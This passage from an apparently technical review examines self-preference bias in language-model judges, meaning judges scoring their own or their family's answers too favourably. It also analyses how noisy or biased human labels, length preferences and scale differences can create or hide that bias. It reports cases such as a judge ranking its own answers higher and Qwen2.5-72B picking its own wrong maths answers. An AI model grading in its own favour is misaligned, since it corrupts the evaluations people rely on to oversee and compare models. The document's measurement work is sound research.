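The starting values are hard to interpret. GPT-4 may have scored its own translations 8 points too high, or it may miss errors in anybody's Yoruba translations. The increase is more informative, because constant leniency cancels out in the subtraction. However, the procedure accepted a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Any judge that makes random errors and keeps the texts it overrates will end up with inflated scores, even if somebody else wrote the texts. So part of the increase may come from selection rather than favouritism.

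A smaller experiment in the same paper tests self-preference more directly. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored 100 translations by a separate translation system, then reworded them and scored the reworded versions. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the originals lower than BLEURT did, which is evidence against general leniency. After rewording, all three models' scores rose relative to BLEURT's. The experiment's weakness is its reliance on BLEURT, because rewording can take a sentence further from the reference translation without making it worse.

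Later evidence suggests that judges should not be assumed to share a common scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model judges with trained human raters of school essays. On one set of essays, the judges' severity varied by 26% of the score range. Severity affected results that depended on the absolute score, but the study could not show that it changed which judges performed best.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored and ranked one another's answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. In an extreme case, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. The scores alone would suggest that Terra was biased against its own answers, but the ranks suggest that it scored strictly overall and favoured its own. Doctors had not finished reviewing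 the answers, so it is not yet known whether Terra or the other judges ranked them better.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale because a judge cannot move every answer up at once. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) switched from scores to rankings for this reason in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They used other models' rankings as the reference, but acknowledged that human rankings would be a more reliable one.

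### Combining expert labels with other judges

Several 2026 studies have both expert labels and a set of outside judges, and it is worth checking which of the two their estimates depend on.

Philipp and colleagues collected physicians' verdicts on 19,000 answers but measured self-preference without them, by comparing each judge's marks for its own answers with the marks that judges from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five judges gave their own answers higher marks than the other judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Because the comparison covers only the judge's own answers, it cannot separate self-preference from general leniency, a problem Spiliopoulou's δ was meant to solve. Comparing each judge's marks for other models' answers with the physicians' verdicts would have shown how lenient the judge was in general.

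*Who Judges Matters* included human labels in its regression. Three researchers with graduate training in language technology compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The study dropped one of the three, who had left no notes and barely agreed with the others beyond chance. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four model judges. On these 248 pairs, an answer's odds of winning were about 45% higher when it came from the judge's own model family. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed the coefficient for this effect only from 0.370 to 0.382, and the paper takes this as a sign that quality does not explain the family bias.

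The conclusion may well be right, but this test could hardly have produced a different one. Each answer had one judge from its own family and three from other families, so good and bad answers had exactly the same share of judges from their own family. Correcting for quality with human labels, however accurate, could therefore change almost nothing.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues calculate how much more often a judge favours responses from its own family than the annotators do, then subtract the same excess for control judges. Suppose the annotators prefer the family's response in 50% of pairs, the judge in 62% and the controls in 57%. The two excesses are 12 and 7 points, which leaves 5 points of self-preference. Subtracting the controls' 57% directly from the judge's 62% gives the same 5 points, because the annotators' figure cancels out when everyone judges the same pairs. The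 paper's finding of positive self-preference in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model therefore depends on the choice of control judges.

Comparing the judge with the controls has an advantage, because the human labels vary a lot between languages. Annotators working from the same instructions called the two responses equally natural in 2.5% of the Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of the French ones. The models may differ less in how naturally they write French, or the small group of French annotators may have been slower to see a difference. Which explanation is right would affect a judge's excess over the annotators, but not the gap between the judge and the controls.

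## What errors in the human labels do to the measured bias

Errors in human labels can make an unbiased judge look biased, even when the errors are random and favour neither side. The size and direction of this false bias depend mainly on how good the judge's own answers are. Strong models tend to look as if they favour their own answers, and weak models as if they underrate theirs. The calculations below are new unless a source is named, and each depends on the assumptions stated with it.

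### Random errors in votes

Suppose a voter and a judge each compare the judge's answer with a rival's, and one of the two answers is better. The voter picks the worse answer with probability e. The judge picks the worse answer with probability j, whether that answer is its own or the rival's, so it has no self-preference bias. Suppose also that the voter's mistakes and the judge's are independent.

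Take only the pairs in which the voter rejected the judge's answer, and let w be the share of those votes that are mistaken. When the vote is right, the judge agrees with probability 1 − j. When the vote is mistaken, the judge agrees only by making the same mistake, which has probability j. So

P(judge picks other | voter picks other) = (1 − w)(1 − j) + wj.

The same reasoning applies to votes for the judge's answer. If v is the share of those that are mistaken, then

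P(judge picks own | voter picks own) = (1 − v)(1 − j) + vj.

Wataoka and colleagues define bias as the second rate minus the first. For this unbiased judge the difference is

false bias = (1 − 2j)(w − v).

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) derives a mixture of the same form for programs that classify people.

The false bias is zero if mistakes are equally common among the votes for and against the judge's answer, but they usually aren't. If the judge is a strong writer, its answers should rarely lose, so a small number of mistaken votes can make up a large share of its losses.

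GPT-4's counts show how large the effect can be. Voters preferred its answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs. If voters were wrong 7.7% of the time and GPT-4 as judge was wrong 5% of the time on both sides, its answer was really better in about 94% of pairs. The two formulas then give 0.946 and 0.423, against the measured 0.945 and 0.425, with no self-preference bias at all. The 278 votes against GPT-4 would break down like this:

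| Votes against GPT-4 | Pairs | GPT-4 picks own | GPT-4 picks other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 162 | 154 | 8 |
| Correct | 116 | 6 | 110 |
| Total | 278 | 160 | 118 |

In this version of events, GPT-4 overruled the voters 160 times and was right to do so 154 times.

The close fit is not evidence that GPT-4 was unbiased. The calculation has three unknowns (the two error rates and the share of pairs GPT-4 deserved to win), and the counts provide three independent numbers, so we should expect a fit this good. A strongly biased GPT-4 and voters who never err would fit the same counts equally well, so the counts alone cannot show which explanation is closer to the truth.

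Comparing win rates, as Zheng's team did, does not avoid the problem. If t is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is really better, an unbiased judge's win rate for itself exceeds the voters' by

(2t − 1)(e − j).

A judge that writes better than its rivals will therefore seem to inflate its own win rate if it makes fewer mistakes than the voters when comparing answers, and to deflate it if it makes more. With t = 0.9, voters wrong 15% of the time and the judge wrong 5% of the time, the judge's win rate is 8 points higher by its own verdicts than by the voters', which is close to the excess Zheng's team found for GPT-4.

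More votes per pair would help. If three people vote independently and each is wrong 7.7% of the time, their majority is wrong only 1.7% of the time:

3 × 0.077² × 0.923 + 0.077³ ≈ 0.017.

With GPT-4 as accurate as before, the false bias falls from about 0.52 to 0.20. With five votes it falls to about 0.06.

These figures assume that the voters' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely because some pairs are harder than others. In an extreme case, voters might always be right on 84.6% of pairs and right only half the time on the rest. The average error is still 7.7%, but a majority of three is also right only half the time on the hard pairs, so pooling votes doesn't reduce the error.

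If all of GPT-4's mistakes fall on the hard pairs where voters also err, it will repeat more of the voters' mistakes, and the false bias will drop to about 0.38. Random voting errors would then leave a good part of the measured bias of 0.52 unexplained.

### Random errors in scores

The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It removes the part of a judge's scores that the human scores can explain and attributes the rest of the judge's advantage for its own outputs to self-preference. Noisy human scores explain too little of the judge's scores, so the regression can count real differences in quality as self-preference.

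Take one judge and one criterion. Let Q be an output's true quality, and let the human score S be Q plus random error. The judge's score is bQ, plus γ if the output is its own, plus random error of its own. Here b is the judge's real sensitivity to quality. Two more quantities matter:

- D is the average quality lead of the judge's own outputs over the others.
- r is the reliability of the human scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from quality and not from error.

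The random part of S predicts nothing about the judge's scores, so the regression finds a slope of br instead of b. On average the judge scores its own outputs bD + γ higher than the others. The human scores differ by D, because random errors cancel out in averages. The regression therefore credits only brD of the judge's gap to quality, which leaves

estimated self term = bD + γ − brD = γ + b(1 − r)D.

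As *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains, it is well known in statistics that error in one predictor pulls its own coefficient toward zero and tends to bias the coefficients of the other predictors, more severely as the error grows. The relevant reliability, r, depends on the variation that remains after accounting for those other predictors. Here, that variation is the differences in quality within the judge's own outputs and within everyone else's, so r is probably a little lower than the reliability for the whole dataset.

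For a rough value of r, take the average alpha of 0.28 in *Play Favorites* as the reliability of one annotator's score. If the three annotators' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters, gives the reliability of their mean:

r = (3 × 0.28) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.28) ≈ 0.54.

With b = 0.8 and D = 0.05, an unbiased judge scores its own outputs 0.040 higher than the others, entirely because they are better. The regression attributes about 0.022 of this gap to quality and the remaining 0.018 to self-preference, which is close to the biases of about 0.02 that Spiliopoulou's team reported. If the judge's outputs were worse than the others by 0.05, the regression would estimate a self-preference of −0.018, and the judge would appear biased against its own outputs.

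However, a lead of 0.05 is a high estimate, because it would span half of the range from 0.90 to 1, where most of the average scores lay. A lead of 0.02 would produce a false bias of only 0.007. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, also showed a positive bias, and if its outputs were below average, noise would have lowered its estimate.

The annotators' agreement varied between criteria, and so does the false bias. Keeping b = 0.8 and D = 0.05 gives:

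| Criterion | Alpha, one annotator | r, mean of three | False self term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, completeness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.011 |
| Logical correctness | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.017 |
| Faithfulness, conciseness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Logical robustness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.027 |

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness. If noise alone explained the measured bias, and each model's lead were the same on every criterion, the bias would be largest in the bottom two rows. These models may have had a bigger lead on logical correctness. Llama 3 8B's negative bias on faithfulness is harder to explain by noise, because the annotators saw hardly any difference between models on that criterion, and random error would not have hidden a difference in the averages.

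### Why a larger sample does not help

Collecting more outputs makes a false self term look more convincing, because the estimate converges to γ + b(1 − r)D rather than γ. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between them was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed it, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false link was significant 92% of the time.

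For the same reliability, they calculated a false-positive rate of 20% with 120 observations and 76% with 30,000, compared with 5% for a sound test, although they assumed much weaker underlying correlations for the larger studies. The rate was usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that includes the 0.54 estimated above. *Play Favorites* has 5,364 outputs, so a narrow confidence interval around a self term does not rule out noise as the source of that term.

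### What the robustness checks can rule out

Spiliopoulou and colleagues ran several checks, and the formula helps show which of them test the effect of noise. Changing the shape of the regression does not test this, because the human scores still contain the same errors.

Dropping the weakest models lowers D for every remaining model, so the slight fall in the self terms is consistent with label noise, although a narrower range of quality also lowers r, which has the opposite effect. Noise could explain the remaining biases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if those two models were still clearly better than the other strong ones.

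Replacing the human scores with averages of only two or three other models' scores would leave the false bias about the same if those averages contained as much random error as the human scores.

The length check is the best evidence against a large effect of noise, although the team ran it for a different reason. If longer outputs really were better, and neither people nor judges favored length for its own sake, then by the same algebra noisy human scores should leave part of the link between length and the judges' scores unexplained. That part equals b(1 − r) times the quality gained per unit of length. With r = 0.54, nearly half of the link should have remained, but almost none did. Either the human scores were more reliable than their alpha indicates, or the judges favored length a little less than the annotators did, which offset the effect of the noise.

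A direct correction would be better than any of these checks. The regression's slope estimates br, and the difference in average human scores estimates D, so a researcher who knows r can subtract

slope × (1 − r) ÷ r × D

from the estimated self term. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the unreliability of a measure into the analysis.

The correction matters because Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores to make them fair. If 0.018 of that estimate comes from noise, the subtraction makes a strong model's score 0.018 too low.

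### When people and judges differ about length

Label bias works differently. Suppose people add h points for every 100 words regardless of quality, and the judge adds g points. Let L be the length of an output in hundreds of words, and ignore random error. The human score is S = Q + hL, so the true quality is S − hL. The judge's score for its own output is then

bQ + gL + γ = bS + (g − bh)L + γ.

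A regression without a term for length pushes the middle part into the self term:

estimated self term = γ + (g − bh)ΔL,

where ΔL is how much longer the judge's own outputs are than other outputs with the same human score. If b = 0.8, g = 0.03 and h = 0.01, a judge whose outputs are 100 words longer appears to have a bias of 0.022 that has nothing to do with authorship. If its outputs are 100 words shorter, the same difference in taste hides a real bias of 0.022, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues warned could happen.

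The direction of the measured bias can change between languages. In the multilingual dataset of Mikhailov and colleagues, answers from the GPT models averaged 200 words in English, the shortest of the five model families. They were the longest in every other language, averaging 313 words in Urdu against 128 for Claude's answers. (The English answers came mainly from GPT-4 and the others from GPT-4o mini.) A GPT judge that favours longer answers more than the annotators do would therefore tend to look biased towards its own family in Urdu and against it in English.

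Adding length to the regression removes this error if the effect of length is roughly linear. But the length term measures only g − bh, the difference between the judge's preference for length and the people's preference scaled by b. When the two match, the length term is zero and the self term is correct, even though both sets of scores are wrong. For example, a model whose outputs are 200 words too long would gain 0.02 in the people's scores and 0.016 in the judge's, and the agreement would make both sets look right.

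When the labels come from human votes, a taste that the voters share with the judge can hide self-preference bias. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 900 pairs and worse in 100. The judge correctly picks its own answer in 855 of the 900. In the other 100, it correctly rejects its own answer 60 times and wrongly picks it 40 times, perhaps because those 40 answers are long and confident. With correct labels, the measured bias is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Now suppose the voters also wrongly prefer those 40 answers but make no other mistakes. They prefer the judge's answer in 940 pairs, and the judge agrees on 895 of them. They reject it in the other 60, and the judge agrees on all of them. The measured bias is then 0.952 − 1, or about −0.05.

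In this example the voters never wrongly reject the judge's answer, but they wrongly accept it in 40% of the pairs it should lose. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves more generally that when label errors are more common for one group than for another, a program can pass a fairness test on the faulty labels and still fail it on the correct ones.

### Comparing the judge with other judges

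Errors in the human labels affect every judge that scores the same outputs, so a researcher can remove much of their effect by comparing judges. The GPT-4 counts would make a good test case. If wrong votes explain GPT-4's apparent bias, an unbiased judge from another developer that errs 5% of the time would also pick GPT-4's answer in about 160 of the 278 pairs that GPT-4 lost, and one that errs 25% of the time would pick it in about 151. If the voters were always right, the two judges would pick it in only about 14 and 70 pairs. High counts from both judges could mean either that the votes were wrong or that the judges share a preference for GPT-4's writing, but in both cases the preference would not be specific to GPT-4 as judge.

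*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific agents, uses scores in the same way and needs no human labels. It takes the gap between a judge's average score for itself and its average score for other models, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges' scores. The result was 0.11 for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the latter is about twice the distance between the top two models on the leaderboard. Sol was the strictest judge on the panel but was much less strict with itself. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth.

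The subtraction removes differences in strictness between judges but not differences in sensitivity. If one judge has sensitivity b₁ and the others have b₂, the subtraction leaves a false bias of (b₁ − b₂)D. This happens because a judge that spreads its scores widely exaggerates a strong model's lead, including its own. The difference between two judges' self terms in the regression contains a smaller error with the same cause, (b₁ − b₂)(1 − r)D.

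*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reduces this problem by first putting every rater's scores on a common scale. The study then took each judge's preference among three models' answers to the same question, subtracted the human preference, and subtracted the average remaining preference of judges from other families. It found no family bias in Sarvam-M, Qwen3 or Llama, with estimates between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations. The human scores cancel out, as in the calculation by Mikhailov and colleagues, so their accuracy doesn't affect the result.

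Comparisons between judges also assume that the other judges are not biased toward the text being scored. Judges from the same family as the one being tested may share its bias, and subtracting their scores will then hide it. Averaging over a larger panel does not solve this if the whole panel shares the bias. *CARE* (2026) points out that many methods for combining judges treat their errors as independent, although shared preferences for long or formal text can make the judges err together.

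Another comparison keeps the judge the same and changes who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, found other models' answers that were also worse, and measured how much more often the judge voted for its own. This avoids the vote formulas' assumption that an unbiased judge errs equally often for and against its own answers. That assumption may fail because a model that cannot answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. On 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline set by votes for the other models' answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, and 20.0 percentage points of that remained after subtracting the baseline.

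The labels in that study came from answer keys or other models. With human votes, the matching would be less secure, because two answers that lost a vote are not necessarily equally bad. If GPT-4 is again an unbiased judge with the error rates used earlier, it picks its own rejected answers 58% of the time, because most of those rejections were mistakes. If the comparison model gives the better answer in 80% of its pairs, compared with 94% for GPT-4, mistaken votes make up only a quarter of its losses, and GPT-4 picks that model's rejected answers 28% of the time. The comparison would then show 30 points of favouritism even though the judge is unbiased.

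Pombal and colleagues raise the related concern that a strong model's failures may be subtler than a weak model's and therefore harder for any judge to spot. When they compared judges' outputs only with those of models in the same third of the quality ranking, or grouped outputs by how hard they were to judge, self-preference shrank in some cases but never disappeared.

### Adding a term for each author

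When the same models write and judge, a regression can include a separate term for each author. Żatuchin used this approach for the choices between human and machine text. The share of choices that judge j makes in favour of author i's text is

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + cⱼ + γ[i = j] + error.

Here μ is an overall average, aᵢ is how much the judges as a group favor author i's text, and cⱼ is how much judge j favors machine text in general. The self term γ applies only when author and judge are the same model. In a complete table, γ equals the average share on the diagonal, where models judge themselves, minus the average share elsewhere. The author term aᵢ absorbs differences in quality, so the estimate needs no human labels, but it also absorbs any preference that all the judges share.

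The method assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to quality. Suppose model A's outputs have a quality of 0.9 and model B's 0.7, and neither judge is biased, but A has a sensitivity of 1 and B has a sensitivity of 0.5. A scores its own outputs 0.90 and B's 0.70, while B scores its own outputs 0.35 and A's 0.45. The self-scores average 0.625 and the scores for the other model average 0.575, which gives a false γ of 0.05. This happens whenever the models that write better outputs are also more sensitive to quality as judges, which seems likely.

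Żatuchin's analysis also shows how easy it is to overstate certainty in such studies. Self-preference looked highly significant (z = 3.9) when he treated individual choices as the unit of analysis. But the shares varied across pairings of author and judge about four times more than expected from chance in the individual choices. When he treated each pairing as the unit, the p-value was 0.14. Collecting more choices per pairing does little to fix this. He estimates that in a five-model study, going from 200 to 3,000 choices per pairing raises the chance of detecting a 5-point effect from 66% to 85%. With eight models, 200 choices per pairing are enough for an 86% chance.

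In *Play Favorites*, all nine models both wrote outputs and judged them, so its data would allow an author term alongside the human scores. The author term would account for differences in average quality between models, leaving the human scores to account only for differences between outputs by the same model. Noise in the human scores would then distort the self term much less.

### Correcting for known human error

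If researchers know how often human labels are wrong, they can correct the measured bias for those errors. Most methods that use error rates this way correct only the judge's errors and treat the human labels as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that people agree or have settled their disagreements beforehand. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also takes the human label as the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates may differ between the models under comparison. This happens with a self-preferring judge, which accepts bad answers more readily when they are its own.

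An appendix by Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, treats the person as an imperfect instrument too. Let s be the probability that a person marks a correct answer as correct, and f the probability that they mark a wrong answer as correct. If the true share of correct answers is θ, people will mark a share m = sθ + f(1 − θ) as correct. Therefore

θ = (m − f) ÷ (s − f).

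The same idea recovers a judge's true error rates. For the arena votes, replace "correct" with "GPT-4's answer is better", and let voters be wrong with probability e on both sides. Let A be the share of all pairs in which GPT-4's answer is better and GPT-4 picks it, and B the share in which its answer is worse and GPT-4 still picks it. The voters and GPT-4 both picked GPT-4's answer in 82.75% of pairs, and GPT-4 alone picked it in 7.15%, so

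0.8275 = (1 − e)A + eB
0.0715 = eA + (1 − e)B.

For any assumed e, these equations give A and B, and from them the corrected bias:

| Assumed voter error | GPT-4's answer really better | GPT-4 right when its answer is better | GPT-4 right when its answer is worse | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.6% | 0.945 | 0.425 | 0.52 |
| 2% | 89.1% | 0.946 | 0.487 | 0.46 |
| 4% | 90.8% | 0.947 | 0.578 | 0.37 |
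| 6% | 92.7% | 0.948 | 0.727 | 0.22 |
| 7.7% | 94.4% | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.00 |

If voters' error rate is above about 8%, the calculation gives a negative B, which is impossible. So if voters are wrong more often than that, the calculation must be wrong to assume that their mistakes are evenly spread and unrelated to GPT-4's.

The correction is very sensitive to e. If experts rechecked 500 votes and found 7.7% wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 points. At the lower end, 5.4%, the corrected bias is 0.27, and the upper end is outside the possible range. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 2,700 rechecked votes, more than the 2,238 in the GPT-4 data. It would be simpler to have the experts judge all the pairs and use their verdicts instead.

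When the error rate is unknown, researchers can still ask how much error it would take to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers can observe arrests but not offences, and police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same offence. The paper therefore varies the assumed share of hidden reoffenders and calculates the range of possible error rates for the tool. For COMPAS, a commercial tool, it assumes enough hidden reoffending among white defendants to make the two races' true reoffending rates equal. Under most versions of this assumption, the racial disparities were larger than the arrest data had suggested.

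For GPT-4, voter errors could account for all of the measured bias if the error rate were about 7.7%. A researcher who could show that voters were wrong between 2% and 6% of the time could put the bias between 0.22 and 0.46, and conclude that some of it was real. Shen and colleagues use bounds like these for the judge's error rates, and researchers could do the same for the voters'.

All of this requires the voters' mistakes to be independent of the judge's once the truth is known, a condition that Choi and colleagues state explicitly. If the voters and the judge both favor long answers, the condition fails and the correction gives a precise-looking but wrong number. Choi and colleagues also note that a single noisy label per item is generally not enough to recover the truth when the voters' reliability is unknown. Researchers then need further assumptions, repeated labels for the same items,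 or experts to settle disagreements.

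## How far human raters agree with one another

When two people compare the same answers and pick different winners, one may have made a mistake, they may want different things, or the answers may be equally good. The cause matters for measuring self-preference because a judge's verdict that differs from one person's label may correct a mistake or match another person's preference. Studies in which several people label the same items show how often raters disagree, and a few help explain why.

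### How often two people agree

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first part of the MT-bench questions, two people agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%. Raters who chose at random would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Results on the second part were nearly the same, except that with ties included, two people agreed slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a person did (66%).

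Most of those raters were graduate students. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) checked the public's votes by having two graduate students judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, without knowing which model was which. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap et al., 2024) made a similar check with three PhD students and 100 battles between models that answer questions about images. Both papers call the students experts.

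| Data | Two experts | Expert and public voter | Expert and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first part, no ties | 81% | – | 85% |
| Chatbot Arena, against Llama-2-13B | 90% | 73% and 78% | 81% and 79% |
| Chatbot Arena, against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 74% and 83% | 76% and 79% |
| VisionArena, no ties | 77% | 72% | – |
| VisionArena, with ties | 59% | 56% | – |

These rates give a rough idea of how many votes could be mistaken. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and two raters independently pick the worse one with probabilities e₁ and e₂. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

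agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

If the MT-bench raters were all equally accurate, 81% agreement means each was wrong about 11% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with them then implies that it was wrong about 6% of the time. For Chatbot Arena, the three agreement rates between the voter and the two students imply that voters were wrong about 22% of the time in the Llama battles and 13% of the time in the GPT-3.5 Turbo battles.

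By the earlier calculation, at most about 8% of the votes that Wataoka's team used can be wrong, if the errors are evenly spread and unrelated to GPT-4's. Either the voters in that dataset were more accurate than the ones Chiang's team checked, or much of the disagreement between people is not independent error.

Agreement also depends on which models are compared. On MT-bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very unequal ones. The six models included LLaMA-13B, whose answers were often easy to reject, and pairs with such a weak model raise the average agreement. A small self-preference bias matters most when two models are close in quality, and people probably also agree with one another least about those pairs.

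Human raters agree more on how models rank than on individual comparisons. Chou's team had students label 516 battles between models and ranked the models by these labels. This ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from public votes, because mistakes and personal tastes partly cancel out over many votes. They don't cancel out when a study compares a judge's verdicts with human votes one at a time.

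### Mistakes that a fact-check can find

The students who relabelled the Chatbot Arena battles checked the models' claims with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. Chiang and colleagues think the students agreed with each other more than with the voters mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They attribute the disagreement between the students mostly to requests that have no single right answer. The voter-error explanation fits the Llama battles well but the GPT-3.5 Turbo battles less well, since in the latter one student agreed with the voters more often (83%) than with the other student (79%).

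The same battles show how the choice of human label can change a verdict on self-preference. GPT-4 also judged them, and one of the two models in every battle, GPT-4-Turbo, was from its own series. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate depended on who was judging:

| Who judged | Wins against Llama-2-13B | Wins against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Public voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
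| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 79.4% |

When GPT-4 judged GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it gave GPT-4-Turbo 3 points more than the public voters did, but 3 points less than one expert and 10 less than the other. A researcher who had only the public votes might suspect a slight bias towards GPT-4-Turbo, but would suspect the opposite after seeing the experts' labels. Both models come from OpenAI, so this isn't a clean test of family bias. GPT-4 gave GPT-4-Turbo fewer wins against Llama than any of the human raters did.

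The sample is too small for a 3-point difference to mean much. GPT-4's random errors would also lower a strong model's win rate, so these figures don't rule out a bias. But all four expert figures are at least 5 points above the voters' figures, as one would expect if voters sometimes missed errors in the weaker model's answers.

### Disagreement among doctors

Physicians sometimes disagree even when they only have to decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, grades answers this way, using criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines why physicians disagree about these decisions. Differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, since answers meet some criteria more often than others. They explain far less of the variation in whether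 physicians disagree, 81.8% of which is specific to the individual case. The analysis found no notable effect of the physician or the medical domain. Uncertainty that more information could have removed doubled the odds of disagreement.

This makes it unlikely that a few careless doctors caused most of the disagreement, so replacing them would probably not help much. Clearer questions might help somewhat. The case-specific part of the disagreement is hard to interpret because it includes both random mistakes and reasonable differences between competent doctors.

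### Comparing a judge with people fairly

A judge that agrees with human labels more often than people agree with one another is not necessarily the better rater. Researchers often compare a judge with a pooled label but compare people with one another, and pooling alone can put the judge ahead. Suppose three people and a judge are each wrong 10.6% of the time, independently. Any two of the people agree 81% of the time. The majority verdict of the three is wrong only about 3% of the time, so the judge agrees with it 87% of the time. The judge appears to be 6 points better than the people although it is exactly as accurate. (Zheng's team compared GPT-4 with individual people, so pooling does not explain its lead on MT-bench.)

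In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on data from three earlier software engineering studies. In one, three raters scored each of 1,163 short descriptions of code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. In another, six volunteers scored 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, for how well they explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The team used the judge that each study had reported as best: GPT-4-turbo for the descriptions, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

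The researchers grouped the items by how far the human raters agreed. All six volunteers gave the same "what" score to only 8.5% of the commit messages and the same "why" score to 21%. On about half of the messages, their scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The three raters of the code descriptions were unanimous more often, on 30–64% of items depending on the criterion and the programming language. Agreement among the nine students was low, with an overall alpha of 0.23.

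The researchers then gave people the same advantage as the judge. They held out one rater at a time, pooled the others' scores by taking the median, and measured how well the held-out rater agreed with that pooled label. All figures here are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| Items | Raters with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out rater with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
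| Commit messages, "why" | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Contested commit messages, "why" | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In the first two columns, the judge beats people on "why" and on readability. Both results reverse with the held-out rater, although the difference for readability is not statistically significant. On the contested messages, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer significant. When the team compared GPT-4 with each volunteer directly instead of pooling, GPT-4 kept a small but significant advantage (0.07).

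Sorting items by disagreement also makes a judge's agreement with human raters look misleadingly high compared with the raters' agreement with one another. An item counts as contested because its raters gave different scores, so their agreement is bound to be low. A rater whose scores weren't used in the sorting will tend to land nearer the middle. On contested code descriptions, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out raters by 0.43 in agreement on content adequacy. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which items were contested. The human led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items and against the same two raters.

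The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall, and all scored significantly below the held-out rater on every criterion. Even on descriptions whose content all three raters had scored identically, their alphas were only 0.52 to 0.68. Part of the shortfall may come from stricter marking, which lowers alpha even when a judge ranks items as people do. The exception was CodeVisionary, a system in which several copies of a smaller model score an item and then negotiate. It reached 0.52 on readability against the held-out rater's 0.40, and its lead was significant in one of the team's stricter checks.

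To summarise a judge in one number, He and colleagues propose giving more weight to items on which people agree. For each item, let C be the average distance between two raters' scores, D the average distance between the judge's score and the raters', and R the distance a random scorer would have. The weight w is R − C, or zero if people agree less than a random scorer would. The judge's score is then

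Σ w(R − D) ÷ Σ w(R − C),

which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a judge as close to the raters as they are to one another. On a scale of 1 to 5 with all scores equally common, an item with scores of 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one with 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one with 1, 3 and 5 has none. A judge that gives 4 to the first two items scores 0.60 whatever it gives the third.

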